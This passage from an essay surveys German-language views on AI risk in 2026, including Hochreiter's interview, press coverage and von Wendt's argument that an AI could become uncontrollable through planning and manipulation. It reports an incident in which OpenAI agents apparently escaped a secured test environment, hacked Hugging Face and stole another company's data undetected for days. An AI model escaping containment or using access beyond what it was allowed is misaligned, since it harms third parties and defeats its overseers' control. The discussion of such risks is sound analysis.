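Sepp Hochreiter, his former student and the co-inventor of LSTM, is even less worried. Judex (2026), in *KI-Forscher Hochreiter*, an interview for the Austrian magazine *trend*, asked him about the fear that AI could exterminate humanity. "I don't see that at all," Hochreiter replied in German. He said AI is a technology like the car and has no will of its own. Judex then brought up the OpenAI agents that had got out of a secured test environment that summer and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hochreiter called this a pure publicity stunt ("reiner PR-Gag"). He said that nothing had broken out by itself, because an AI needs an instruction, and that somebody must have left open a connection to the internet. If told to look for every way that might lead to a certain result, he said, the system would produce one, and the computer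 would carry it out without knowing that the system was supposed to stay locked in.

Schmidhuber's explanation of the mechanism is sensible, and it also fairly describes what worries the people he disagrees with. Omohundro's chess robot has no will of its own either, only a goal that somebody gave it. The claim that the incident was a publicity stunt is harder to believe. A frightening story can advertise how powerful a model is, but according to Schlak, OpenAI also had to disclose that an agent had stolen another company's data and that nobody had discovered the theft for several days.

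Hochreiter and Schmidhuber are both calm about AI, but for nearly opposite reasons. Hochreiter says AI has no aims of its own, while Schmidhuber expects it to have aims that lie elsewhere. The two views are compatible if Hochreiter means today's systems and Schmidhuber those of the 2040s, but then Hochreiter's reason will no longer apply once AI has its own aims, leaving only Schmidhuber's. They also disagree about the concentration of control over AI. Hochreiter considers monopolisation one of the justified fears because the large language models are all in American and Chinese hands and pass on the outlook of the texts they learned from. He warns that Europe could lose its cultural knowledge if nobody feeds it into the models.

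The neuroinformatician Christoph von der Malsburg holds a position between theirs. In hpd's *Gegenwärtige KI ist nur ein gefährliches Spielzeug in der Hand des Menschen* ("Present AI is only a dangerous toy in human hands", 2026), he argues that machines cannot develop real autonomy unless they are rooted in a physical and social environment. Schmidhuber would agree about the physical environment, and his robots are meant to connect AI to it.

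Much of the German-language press was gloomier that September. Löpfe's *Warum die Angst vor der Superintelligenz wächst* (2026), on the Swiss news site Watson, described growing fear of extinction. Stoppel's *Wie könnte eine Super-KI die Menschheit auslöschen?* (2026), on the German site n-tv, used a thought experiment to show how a superintelligence might wipe out humanity. It appeared after an employee's departure from the AI company Anthropic had stirred up the debate. In Schwarzwälder Bote's *Düstere Warnungen* (2026), an expert warned that humans could stand in the way of an AI's goals, which is the objection to the ant comparison. Within days, the same paper's *Weltuntergang durch KI* (2026) asked whether such scenarios distract from the real dangers.

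On 20 October the AI researcher Hans Uszkoreit, an ethicist and a digital expert argued about the risks of AI on Markus Lanz's ZDF talk show. According to Express' *Als Expertin über „relativ katastrophale Untergangsszenarien“ durch die KI spricht* (2026), Lanz interrupted when one guest spoke of "relatively catastrophic" doom scenarios. In November the public broadcaster ARD showed a documentary in which leading computer scientists discussed humanity's "last invention" and the possible end of civilisation. Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Nobelpreisträger über KI* (2026) called it perhaps the most important television documentary of the year. The article's headline and summary do not name Schmidhuber.

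In March 2024, Reinhard Heil interviewed Karl von Wendt, a German novelist who writes science fiction as Karl Olsberg, in German. Heil introduced him as an activist as well as a writer, and they discussed how AI might get out of control and threaten humanity's existence or permanently limit its prospects. Von Wendt had argued in an English essay in 2022 that an AI need not surpass people at everything to become uncontrollable. It only has to be better at the things that decide a struggle for control, such as planning and manipulation. If he is right, the most dangerous period comes before the kind of machines that Schmidhuber expects to leave for space exist, and their eventual loss of interest in people would come too late to help.
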